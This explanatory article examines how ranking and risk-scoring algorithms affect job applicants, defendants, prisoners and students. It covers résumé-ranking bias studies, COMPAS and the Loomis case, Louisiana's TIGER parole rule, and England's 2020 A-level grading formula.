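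*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on matched résumés. The models rank candidates by comparing embeddings, the numerical summaries described earlier. For well-paid jobs, they ranked White candidates above Black ones about 84% of the time. This figure is much larger than Gao's partly because rankers that compare embeddings almost never produce an exact tie, so even a tiny difference in score puts one candidate ahead. The résumés also mentioned memberships of racial and ethnic associations, which are stronger signals of race than a name.

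Removing names from applications does little to hide an applicant's background. Chen and Xiao's models identified it correctly from the remaining text in 76% of cases, even though all the résumés listed the same language. When the hints were faint, the rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model. The models made little use of this information when they scored résumés one at a time, and any common gap between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

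A small average gap can hide large differences between individuals. Roy and colleagues compared surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Tribes with other surnames and found no significant difference overall. But GPT-OSS gave the same software engineer's résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases afterwards, and the protected surname did better in some of them, so the differences look more like arbitrariness than prejudice. Either way, the applicant who scored 55 could discover the problem only by applying again under another name.

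### Does a human reviewer catch the mistakes?

Employers often answer such worries by pointing out that a person makes the decision. In one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they reject nobody without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Wilson and colleagues tested how much protection human review gives applicants. They asked 528 people to choose interviewees for 16 occupations over 1,526 rounds. Each round offered five male candidates for one job. Four were about equally qualified, two of them White and the other two both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth lacked the right qualifications. Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates, sometimes with recommendations they believed came from an AI.

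Participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates when they received no recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases, whether the bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Hiring experience made no measurable difference. When participants first took a test of unconscious associations between race and status, they selected candidates who didn't fit the stereotype 13% more often.

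The 90% figure measures how often the favoured group supplied most of the three picks. If nobody picked the unqualified man, every participant chose both men from one group and one from the other. At 90%, each man in the favoured group therefore had a 95% chance of an interview, and each man in the other group had a 55% chance. With no bias, all four would have had a 75% chance, so the bias seriously reduced the other group's chances without excluding them.

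The participants also had little reason to resist the AI. The four candidates were equally good, so following its recommendations didn't mean choosing a worse one, and nobody saw enough rounds to notice a pattern easily. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether reviewers would reject a plainly wrong recommendation. Wilson thinks they might, and said that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". But the audits suggest that bias in current models is mostly too small to be obvious in a single shortlist. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, an article about the same experiment, argues that rules requiring a human reviewer fall short for this reason.

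The better gender balance of the recruiters' lists at Jobindex suggests that reviewers sometimes improve on a ranking algorithm, but they can correct only the part of the list they read.

Overruling the software can also make things worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test covered skills, personality and how applicants would handle situations at work. It labelled 48% of applicants green (the best rating), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the label but could ignore it. The data covered nearly 266,000 hires, about 91,000 of them after the companies introduced the test.

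The labels predicted how long workers stayed. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer than those rated yellow, who had stayed 18 days longer than those rated red. These differences are meaningful in jobs where half the workers leave within about 99 days. Hoffman and colleagues then counted the exceptions managers made, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. The managers who made the most exceptions had hires who left sooner, which suggests that managers made some exceptions without knowing anything useful that the test had missed.

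The conclusion that managers are often biased or mistaken depends on some assumptions. The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. They also judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Output per hour, available for about a quarter of the workers, was much the same for all three colours, so the test did not predict productivity. The researchers found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive people either.

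Employers might reasonably conclude from this that managers should have less freedom to overrule a good test. That would hurt red applicants, who can be hired ahead of green ones only when a manager makes an exception. Some of those exceptions will have been good decisions, even if the average one was not.

Wilson's participants trusted the software too much, while some of Hoffman's managers trusted it too little. Neither group had a reliable way to tell when the software was wrong. Reviewers help most when they have relevant information that the software lacks.

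### Can a more accurate ranking leave applicants worse off?

Even then, the result may be good for the employer but bad for some applicants. *Optimal Selection Using Algorithmic Rankings with Side Information* (Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) analyses an employer who can interview only one candidate. The employer sees a ranking that contains errors and knows which candidates already have a job. Good candidates are more likely to be employed, but employed candidates are less likely to accept an offer.

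In the simplest version, one candidate is excellent and the others are worth nothing to the employer. Suppose the top-ranked candidate has a job and the second does not. The employer compares what each is worth on average:

value of first ÷ value of second = (P₁ ÷ P₂) × r ÷ γ

P₁ and P₂ are the chances that the ranker puts the excellent candidate first or second. The odds that an ordinary candidate is out of work, divided by the same odds for the excellent one, give r, which measures how strongly having a job points to the excellent candidate. The employer divides an employed candidate's value by the penalty γ because that candidate may decline. If the result is above 1, the employer interviews the first candidate, and if it is below 1, the second.

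In an invented example, ordinary candidates are out of work 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) and the excellent candidate 40% of the time (odds of 2 to 3), so r is 6. Few employed people would move to this employer, so γ is 12. The ranker puts the excellent candidate first 36% of the time and second 24% of the time, a ratio of 1.5. The result is 1.5 × 6 ÷ 12 = 0.75, so the unemployed candidate in second place gets the interview.

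Suppose the employer now buys a better ranker, which puts the excellent candidate first 60% of the time and second 20% of the time. The result becomes 3 × 6 ÷ 12 = 1.5, so the employer interviews the person who already has a job. The unemployed candidate has the same qualifications, rank and competitor as before, and loses only because the employer now has more reason to trust the ranking.

Donahue and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. If an employer prefers available candidates but will look only a limited distance down the list for one, a more accurate ranker makes it more likely that the person chosen already has a job, because the employer looks less far down and the people at the top are more often employed. If the employer prefers employed candidates, greater accuracy can make this more or less likely. In the simple version, the employer gains from the extra accuracy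 in both cases.

Ranking first can also become less valuable when the ranker improves. A better ranker may put strong candidates who already have jobs first more often, and an employer who avoids employed candidates may then skip the top candidate more often. A company that judged its ranker by how often employers chose the top candidate could mistake this improvement for a fault.

This is a mathematical model of a single employer, and nobody has measured how large the effect is in practice. It also treats an interview as equally valuable to everyone. An unemployed person may need it more, but an employed one could use a second offer to negotiate higher pay. Donahue and colleagues mention a field experiment in an online job market in which most employers seemed to prefer available candidates. In the model, when employers have that preference, greater accuracy shifts interviews towards people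 with jobs. They suggest that hiding candidates' employment status might make selection fairer, although employers would then have to guess who was likely to accept.

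## What do risk scores decide for defendants and prisoners?

A risk score may affect whether defendants await trial in jail, what sentence they get and whether prisoners have any chance of parole. Unlike a low-ranked job applicant, who can apply to another employer, they cannot pick another court or parole board. The best-known American risk score is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the company Northpointe, now called equivant, first developed in 1998.

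### What a COMPAS score of 4 means

COMPAS ranks a person's risk against a comparison population on a scale from 1 to 10, so a score of 4 does not mean a 40% chance of reoffending. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), if a man scores 4, 60% of the comparison population looks riskier than he does and 30% looks less risky. The other 10% share his score.

The software first turns a person's record and answers into a raw score. Northpointe has already sorted a *norm group*, a fixed sample of people assessed earlier, by raw score and divided it into ten roughly equal parts called deciles. A defendant gets the number of the decile their raw score falls into. On the general recidivism scale for one large norm group, for example, a raw score of −0.5 gives a 4 and a raw score of −0.3 gives a 5. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, so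 about 30% of any norm group is "high risk" regardless of how many of its members reoffend.

Because the norm group is fixed, a defendant's rank doesn't change when somebody else is arrested, unlike an applicant's rank, which can fall when a stronger candidate applies. But a defendant's rank can change if the agency picks a different norm group. The guide lists eight, divided by sex and by whether people are in prison, in jail or on probation. Northpointe warns that a low score relative to a group of highly violent offenders would not necessarily mean a low risk of violence. Wisconsin's corrections department had to choose a norm group itself. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report, compares more than 21,000 of the state's assessments from 2012 and 2013 with Northpointe's norm group to decide which to use in future.

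The deciles also cover unequal ranges of raw scores. In the same norm group, the top decile of general recidivism runs from about 0.6 to 1.9, a range as wide as deciles 4 to 9 combined. Someone near the top of that range could therefore lower their raw score a lot and still get a 10, while a small drop could move someone else from medium to low risk.

New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) followed 16,303 people on probation and found that the rearrest rate rose with each decile of the risk score. Northpointe measures accuracy by the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. In the studies it cites, this chance was between 67% and 73% for any new arrest, compared with 50% for guessing. The scale therefore ties roughly three in ten such pairs or puts them in the wrong order, which matters a lot if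 a judge treats a score as a fact about the person.

### Loomis and Rodríguez: what can a person learn about a secret score?

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. The state said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and said he drove the car only afterwards, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. He pleaded guilty to lesser charges, including trying to flee an officer. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high on all three risk scales (pretrial, general and violent), and the judge cited that assessment.

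Loomis appealed, arguing that using the score violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure. Northpointe treated the weights as a trade secret, so he could not challenge the science behind them. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. On 13 July 2016 the state's supreme court ruled against him, 7–0. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and criminal record the assessment was based on, and that considering sex made the predictions more accurate.

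In *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court restricted how judges may use COMPAS risk scores. According to Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, judges may not use a score to justify a longer or shorter sentence, but they may use it to help decide whether someone can take part in a programme outside prison and on what terms. Reports containing scores must warn that the method is proprietary, that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin, and that some studies raise questions about whether it disproportionately rates Black offenders as high risk. The justices also note in the ruling that COMPAS does not predict "the specific likelihood that an individual offender will reoffend".

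These warnings call for caution but give a judge no way to know how far to discount a particular score. They helped Loomis even less, since the justices upheld his sentence. They did so because, according to *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* by the vendor, equivant, the sentencing judge had other independent reasons and the score was not "determinative". To show that a score mattered, a defendant must therefore show that the judge would have decided differently without it, which is very hard when judges usually give several reasons. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

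The case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, suggests that checking the inputs to a risk score may not be enough to challenge it. *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, reports that a parole board turned him down despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. His COMPAS risk score was high. Rodríguez found that an official had answered one of the assessment's questions about him wrongly, but he could not show how much the mistake had raised his score because the weight given to each question was secret. The board released him at a later hearing.

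Rodríguez, like Loomis, could see the inputs, and he had found a real error, but he had no way to show how it affected his score. Somebody with access to the software could have entered the right answer and compared the two scores without Northpointe publishing its formula. Secrecy kept Rodríguez from doing the calculation himself, but the lack of any procedure for getting it done seems to have hurt him just as much.

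### TIGER: a score that closes the door to parole

A COMPAS score is one of several things a judge considers. In Louisiana, a score from a tool called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) can rule out parole by itself. The state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built TIGER with a federal grant of $1.75 million. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, told ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, that it was meant to identify the prisoners who most needed counselling, therapy or job training before their release. When the parole board began using the score in 2018, it was one factor among many.

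A law signed in March 2024 changed that. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest* (2024), from 1 August 2024 the board could grant parole only by unanimous vote, and only to prisoners with a low-risk rating. Prisoners also needed three years without a major disciplinary offence, at least 100 hours of pre-release classes where available, any drug treatment that applied to them, and an educational or job-training qualification. The bill carries over the low-risk condition from earlier law, where it seems to have been one of the benchmarks for parole by majority vote. The law refers to any validated instrument approved by the head of the corrections department, without naming TIGER, so the department head could change who qualifies for parole by approving a different tool.

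Two months before Calvin Alexander's hearing in September 2024, officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Officials had told him "there is nothing I can do to change it". He was 70 and nearly blind, used a wheelchair, and was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had done most of what the law asks. In prison he had learned a trade, attended anger-management classes, signed up for drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record, and his daughter had prepared a room for him. But past parole violations count heavily in the score, and decades earlier he had broken the terms of his parole by drinking and staying out after curfew.

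ProPublica found that most of TIGER's factors concern the prisoner's past: crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. None of these reflects what a prisoner has done in prison to reform. *Recourse*, meaning advice on the easiest change that would reverse a decision, cannot help a prisoner whose score depends on what he did in the 1990s.

Some researchers prefer fixed facts because they come from official records and are more objective and reliable than an interviewer's judgement of someone's attitude. A prisoner also cannot fake an age at first arrest. Northpointe, however, argues in its guide that a risk scale should include things that can change, so that officials can measure whether a person's risk has fallen. Fixed facts may be good enough for deciding who needs help after release, but they are much harder to defend as a condition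 of parole, because parole exists partly to reward change.

Fixed facts can also reflect more than a person's own conduct. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor at the University of Virginia, told ProPublica that counting past employment penalises people who grew up where jobs were scarce. She added that Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at about the same rate, but police arrest Black users more often. Nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners are Black. The law may also be unconstitutional. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that it appears to make existing sentences harsher after the fact, because the original sentences of prisoners sentenced earlier included the chance of parole.

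Alonzo Allen had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar record, including two revoked paroles, but his hearing was in 2021, when the parole board could still release someone with that score. A warden spoke up for him, a board member asked him whether the score might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole. His success doesn't prove the tool inaccurate, because even if 40 of every 100 people with a given score reoffend, 60 do not. But only someone who looks at the individual has a chance of telling which group he belongs to, and the law now prevents the board from acting on that judgment.

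About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings in early 2025, though not all of them would have been eligible for parole anyway. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores between August and mid-December 2024. In a later analysis, ProPublica compared Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office with the two years before:

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
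|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |

If the board had kept granting parole at the old rate, 714 hearings would have freed about 343 people. By that estimate, about three-quarters of the fall came from the drop in hearings and the rest from a stricter board. TIGER cannot account for the whole drop in hearings. The law tightened other conditions at the same time, and the parole board's director, Francis Abbott, points out that reforms in 2017 had already released many of the people who were easiest to parole.

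The rule was still in force in May 2026, when Webster and Maldonado (2026) reported in *Louisiana's tough-on-crime policies stand to cost public millions more* that the number of state prisoners had risen by about 8% in two years. By then the legislature had begun to make exceptions. It had passed a bill restoring medical parole, which the 2024 changes had abolished, and another that takes 90 days off the sentence of a prisoner who earns an associate's degree, usually a two-year college qualification. The second bill lets prisoners shorten their sentences through their own effort, but it does not change the risk score.

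### Chicago's list of people likely to be in a shooting

Police can also act on a score before anyone has been charged with a new crime. In 2013 the Chicago Police Department began testing the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot. The first version used arrest records to trace links between people and earlier homicide victims. The department gave 426 names to local commanders, who were supposed to intervene, for instance by visiting people at home to warn them and offer help.

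*Predictions put into practice* (2016), by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, evaluated the pilot by comparing people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were about as likely to become victims of a shooting, but more likely to be arrested for one. The researchers suggest that some officers used the list to look for suspects after shootings. If so, the list did little to protect people and exposed them to more police attention. People were not randomly assigned to the list, so an unmeasured difference between the groups could explain part of the gap in arrests.

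The list also missed most victims, because shootings are rare and spread across many people. Only three of the 405 people killed in the following year were on it. Later versions scored nearly 400,000 people on a scale up to 500. The scores used facts such as age at the latest arrest and whether the person had been shot before, so being a victim could raise someone's rank.

The police stopped using the list in November 2019. Two months later, the city's inspector general published a review criticising unreliable scores, poor training and the use of arrests that had not led to convictions. An arrest could raise a person's rank even if a court had cleared them. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban exempts tools that support a human assessment based on objective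 facts linked to criminal activity, so a European police force might try to bring a version of the Chicago list within the exemption by basing it on criminal records.

### Why could COMPAS not be fair in both senses?

The public argument about risk scores largely dates from May 2016, when ProPublica published an investigation of the COMPAS risk-scoring software. Its reporters obtained the scores of over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked which of them faced new charges within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that the software was far more likely to wrongly rate Black defendants as higher risk than White defendants, and more likely to wrongly rate White defendants as low risk than Black defendants. *Machine Bias* (2016) reports that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than White defendants to get a higher-risk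 score after the reporters adjusted for factors such as age and criminal history.

Northpointe replied that the reporters had measured the wrong thing. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often people with such scores reoffend, and by that standard COMPAS treated the two groups about equally. Both sides could get their figures from the same data, counting scores of 5 and above as higher risk:

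| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the middle two rows and Northpointe on the last. A tool generally cannot equalise all three when the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose a hypothetical tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In a group of 100 where 50 will reoffend, it correctly flags 30 people and wrongly flags 20, or 40% of the 50 who will not reoffend. In another group of 100 where only 30 will reoffend, it correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 12, or 17% of the 70 who will not. The flags are equally accurate in both groups, but people who will not reoffend are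 more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, set out the general relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × (1 − m)

Two groups may reoffend at different rates. If the same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both, then its false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it flags, must differ between the groups. The only exception is a tool that never flags anyone who would not reoffend.

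The arithmetic doesn't settle which measure should count. The false positive rate matters most to defendants who would not reoffend, because it is their chance of being wrongly labelled dangerous. Equalising it would usually require different cutoffs for Black and White defendants, so two people with the same predicted risk could get different labels. Many people would call that unfair too, and American courts might well find it unlawful.

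Both sides also took the outcome data at face value. Movva (2021) objects in *Fairness Deconstructed* that arrest records reflect how the police treat a community as well as what its members do. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing. A score can then predict future arrests accurately while overstating how much more crime one group commits, and choosing a different row of the table would not correct this.

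### Do judges follow the scores, and would it be better if they did?

The first argument for risk scores is that human decisions are inconsistent. Louisiana assigns parole board members to cases at random, so each should see a similar mix over time. Yet ProPublica found that two members voted for release in only about 21% of cases, while the board's chair did so nearly twice as often. Because release requires a unanimous vote, a prisoner's freedom depends partly on which members hear the case, whereas a risk score would at least be the same for any panel.

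Scores can also help prisoners get released. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) credits TIGER with helping to cut Louisiana's prison population from more than 35,000 in 2017 to under 27,000, but the state also relaxed its sentencing and parole laws in 2017, so TIGER's share of the decline is unclear. TIGER's developers say it was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 62% for the tool it replaced, which had rated most prisoners medium risk. They also found that, in 15 years of data, no one convicted of second-degree murder had returned to prison after release, which gave a parole board a reason to free people it might otherwise have feared. Legislators later turned TIGER's rating into a requirement, and it then helped to keep people in prison.

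*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, used New York City arrest records to simulate releasing defendants in order of an algorithm's predicted risk, lowest first. In the simulation, judges could have jailed up to 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. The researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released, based on similar defendants whom more lenient judges let go.

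Real judges have behaved differently from the simulated ones. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, and to presume that people at low or moderate risk should not have to pay money. Stevenson, the economist who criticised TIGER, found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the judges gradually returned to their old habits. The economist Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for moderate-risk White ones. Defendants with the same score can therefore be treated differently when judges choose whether to follow it.

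Some overrides have a better justification. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). Defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, so judges were paying attention to the scores. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky largely because of their age. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. They were weighing blame as well as risk, and a prediction of rearrest doesn't measure blame.

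A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested more directly whether scores improve decisions. The judge saw a pretrial risk assessment in a randomly chosen set of cases and not in the rest. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues reported in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025) that seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with the score alone would have made the decisions worse, mainly by imposing cash bail on more people who did not need it.

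## What happens when a formula puts students in order?

A judge can usually disregard a risk score, but a formula largely determined the grades that school leavers in England received in August 2020, for exams they had never sat. These were A levels, which most pupils take at 18, usually in three subjects. Universities make most offers on condition that the applicant gets certain grades, so someone who gets a B instead of an A can lose their place.

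The government had cancelled the exams in March because of COVID-19. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, then asked teachers what grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject and how the pupil ranked among classmates. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades, which they tend to do generously. If the teachers' grades had stood, the share of A*s, the top grade, would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. Ofqual therefore kept the teachers' rankings for most pupils but replaced the grades teachers had predicted for them.

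### From a school's past results to a pupil's grade

The model first predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject. For every grade, it used this formula:

predicted share = past share + r × (expected share now − expected share then)

The past share is the proportion of the school's recent pupils who got that grade or better. The part in brackets adjusts for a stronger or weaker year group. Ofqual knew how often pupils nationally with given results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, went on to get each A-level grade. It applied those rates to the school's earlier and current pupils, and used the difference to estimate how much better or worse the current group would do. Some pupils had no GCSE results on file, so Ofqual multiplied the adjustment by r, the proportion of pupils who had them.

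In Ofqual's own worked example, 35 pupils take a subject at a school where 6.7% of earlier pupils got an A*. National rates imply 5.2% for the earlier pupils and 6.5% for the current ones, and r is 0.89:

6.7% + 0.89 × (6.5% − 5.2%) = 7.9%

Since 7.9% of 35 is 2.8, the three pupils the teachers ranked highest get an A*. The next five get an A, and so on down to the 35th. Even if the teacher expected a pass, that pupil gets a U, which is a fail, because about 4% of the school's earlier pupils failed.

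Finally, Ofqual placed all the pupils in a subject on one national scale and adjusted the grade boundaries to bring the national totals close to its forecast.

An invented example shows how this could affect a strong pupil at a school with weak results. Over three years, 60 pupils took maths there, and none got an A*. This year 20 pupils are taking it, and their GCSE results as a group are similar to those of the earlier pupils.

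| Grade | Earlier pupils (of 60) | Grades available this year (of 20) | Pupils who get it, by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 0 | nobody |
| A | 6 | 2 | 1–2 |
| B | 15 | 5 | 3–7 |
| C | 21 | 7 | 8–14 |
| D | 12 | 4 | 15–18 |
| E | 6 | 2 | 19–20 |

The first-ranked pupil gets an A, even if the teacher has never taught anyone better.

The GCSE adjustment may not raise this pupil's grade. Suppose the pupil's GCSE results are in the top tenth nationally, and the pupil takes the place of a middling one. In Ofqual's illustrative national rates, pupils in the top tenth had a 36% chance of an A* and a 79% chance of at least an A. For the middling pupil, the chances were 0.5% and 7%. The school's expected number of A*s rises from 0 to 0.36, which rounds to none. Its expected number of grades at A or above rises from 2 to 2.72, which rounds to three. The extra A goes to the pupil ranked third,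 so the strong pupil's GCSE results raise a classmate's grade but not their own. A lower national boundary in the final step could still have raised the strong pupil's grade, but the pupil had no influence over that.

Ofqual had a serious argument for using a model. Schools had prepared their grades without common guidance, so a pupil with a cautious teacher would have lost out to an equally good pupil with a generous one. Ofqual also tested the model on 2019 data, leaving out schools with very few pupils in a subject. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the model predicted more than 90% of grades to within one grade, but a one-grade error is enough to lose a university place. Ofqual compared pupils by sex, ethnicity and family background and found no sign that the process had introduced bias, though such averages can look normal even when the model badly misjudges an unusual pupil.

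### Why small classes did better

Past results are a poor guide to how a class of four will do, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for small groups. It measured a group's size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils entered this year and the number entered in earlier years, an average that stays fairly close to the smaller number. Ofqual used only the teachers' grades if this mean was under 5, only the model's grades if it was above 15, and a mix of the two in between. For example, a school with 8 pupils this year and 24 in earlier years has a harmonic mean of 12, which gives the teachers' grades a weight of 30%.

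Teachers were generous on the whole, so this helped pupils in small classes. Nearly 70% of schools offering German fell into the smallest category, compared with 9% of those offering maths. The share of pupils with an A or better was 15.8 percentage points above the statistical forecast in German and 0.4 points above it in maths. Ofqual had considered lowering everyone's results to compensate, but decided this would be unfair to pupils in larger classes.

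The rule also seems to have favoured private schools, where classes are often small. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual described such differences between types of school as typical of any year, but no type had moved by more than 1.9 points the year before.

### Withdrawn in four days

On 12 August, the day before pupils got their results, Ofqual's *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) assured them that every grade was based on teachers' judgements, "either wholly, or in combination with the statistics". In a large class, the only teacher judgement the model used was the rank order of the pupils. The model lowered 39% of the 718,276 A-level grades from the teacher's grade: 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. It raised about 2%.

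Pupils had little scope to appeal. They could not challenge their teacher's grade or ranking, and only their school could appeal the calculation, mostly over the data or the procedure. They could sit an exam in the autumn, but that was too late for most university courses starting that year. A member of a UK Parliament committee later recounted that Ofqual published rules on 15 August for using mock exam results in appeals, then retracted them.

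On 17 August, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, made a U-turn, having promised "no U-turns" the week before, according to The Independent. In its announcement, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, the government acknowledged "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes". Each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

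The correction came too late to restore what some applicants had lost, and the new grades did not create any more places. University College London told applicants who now met their offer for medicine that it could guarantee them a place only for the following year.

### Why did these pupils win?

People who are ranked rarely get a whole ranking withdrawn, let alone in four days, as these pupils did. The pupils all got their results on the same morning, so they could see at once that many others had the same complaint. A pupil who got a B when the teacher had submitted an A also had evidence of a disagreement, and Ofqual's own figures showed how common such disagreements were. Erin Kistler, who applied to PayPal through Eightfold's software, had no second score to compare with the first.

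Knowing the result was probably not enough by itself to change it. Calvin Alexander knew that Louisiana's TIGER tool rated him a moderate risk, and he still could not get a parole hearing. In England, every pupil already had another grade on file that could replace the formula's. Using the higher of the two grades took nothing visible away from anyone, whereas a rejected job applicant can usually be hired only if somebody else is not. Ministers also had to answer to many angry families, just after Scotland had dropped a similar system.

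It is hard to tell from a single case which of these mattered most. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, thought the policy was never likely to succeed, because nothing could offset the feeling of unfairness at being graded without an exam (Civil Service World's *A-Level row*). If he was right, a more accurate formula might have failed too. The pupils were still ranked afterwards, by their teachers' judgement instead of a formula, and those with generous teachers gained most from the change.

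### Wisconsin's dropout scores

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The system used more than 40 facts, including test scores, family income, race and the size of the school. Pupils had no results day, but those ranked as high risk were supposed to get help, such as tutoring or counselling.

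Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked DEWS predictions for about 215,000 pupils and found that it ranked them reasonably accurately. On-time graduation rates were 97% for pupils labelled low risk, 83% for moderate risk and just under 70% for high risk, so most pupils labelled high risk still graduated on time.

The scores were too pessimistic, and more so for White pupils. Among pupils with an actual 80% chance of graduating, White pupils scored about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. Both scores are low enough for a high-risk label, but a school that started with the lowest scores would reach these White pupils before the non-White pupils, who needed help just as much.

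Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels helped pupils by comparing those just above and just below a cutoff. DEWS labelled pupils high risk if their score, plus an error margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. Pupils close to the cutoff are nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation there is probably an effect of the label. Being labelled high risk instead of moderate seemed to raise the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the label may have done nothing or helped a lot. The comparison also provides little evidence about the pupils with the lowest scores, who were far from the cutoff.

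One possible reason for such a weak result is that a score helps nobody until a school acts on it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that schools got no set instructions on how to respond, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether the state needed to score individuals. Wisconsin's schools are so segregated by income and race that a pupil's school and district predict dropout almost as well as the pupil's own record. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers calculate that choosing whom to help by school and district would raise graduation at least as much as using DEWS scores, without labeling any child. They warn that this may not hold in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

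The department published the scores on a website for school staff, so pupils would generally have learned of their label only if an adult told them. Kennise Perry, a former pupil, could only guess that her schools had considered her high risk. "You're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them," she said in The Markup's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023). Perdomo's results don't show that the label harmed pupils. But a pupil who wanted to dispute the label would first have had to find out about it, and could not have changed the family income or school size that contributed to it.

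### Parcoursup: thousands of separate rankings

French school leavers apply to higher education through a national website called Parcoursup. When a course has too many applicants, a committee at the institution ranks them and may use software to do it. Each committee sets its own criteria within a national framework, whereas Ofqual's model applied one formula to everyone. An applicant who ranks low for one course may therefore rank high for another that uses different criteria, which gives applicants some ability to go elsewhere.

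The system replaced one in which nearly 170 courses had resorted to lotteries, according to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. A lottery is easy to understand, but students can't improve their chances by studying.

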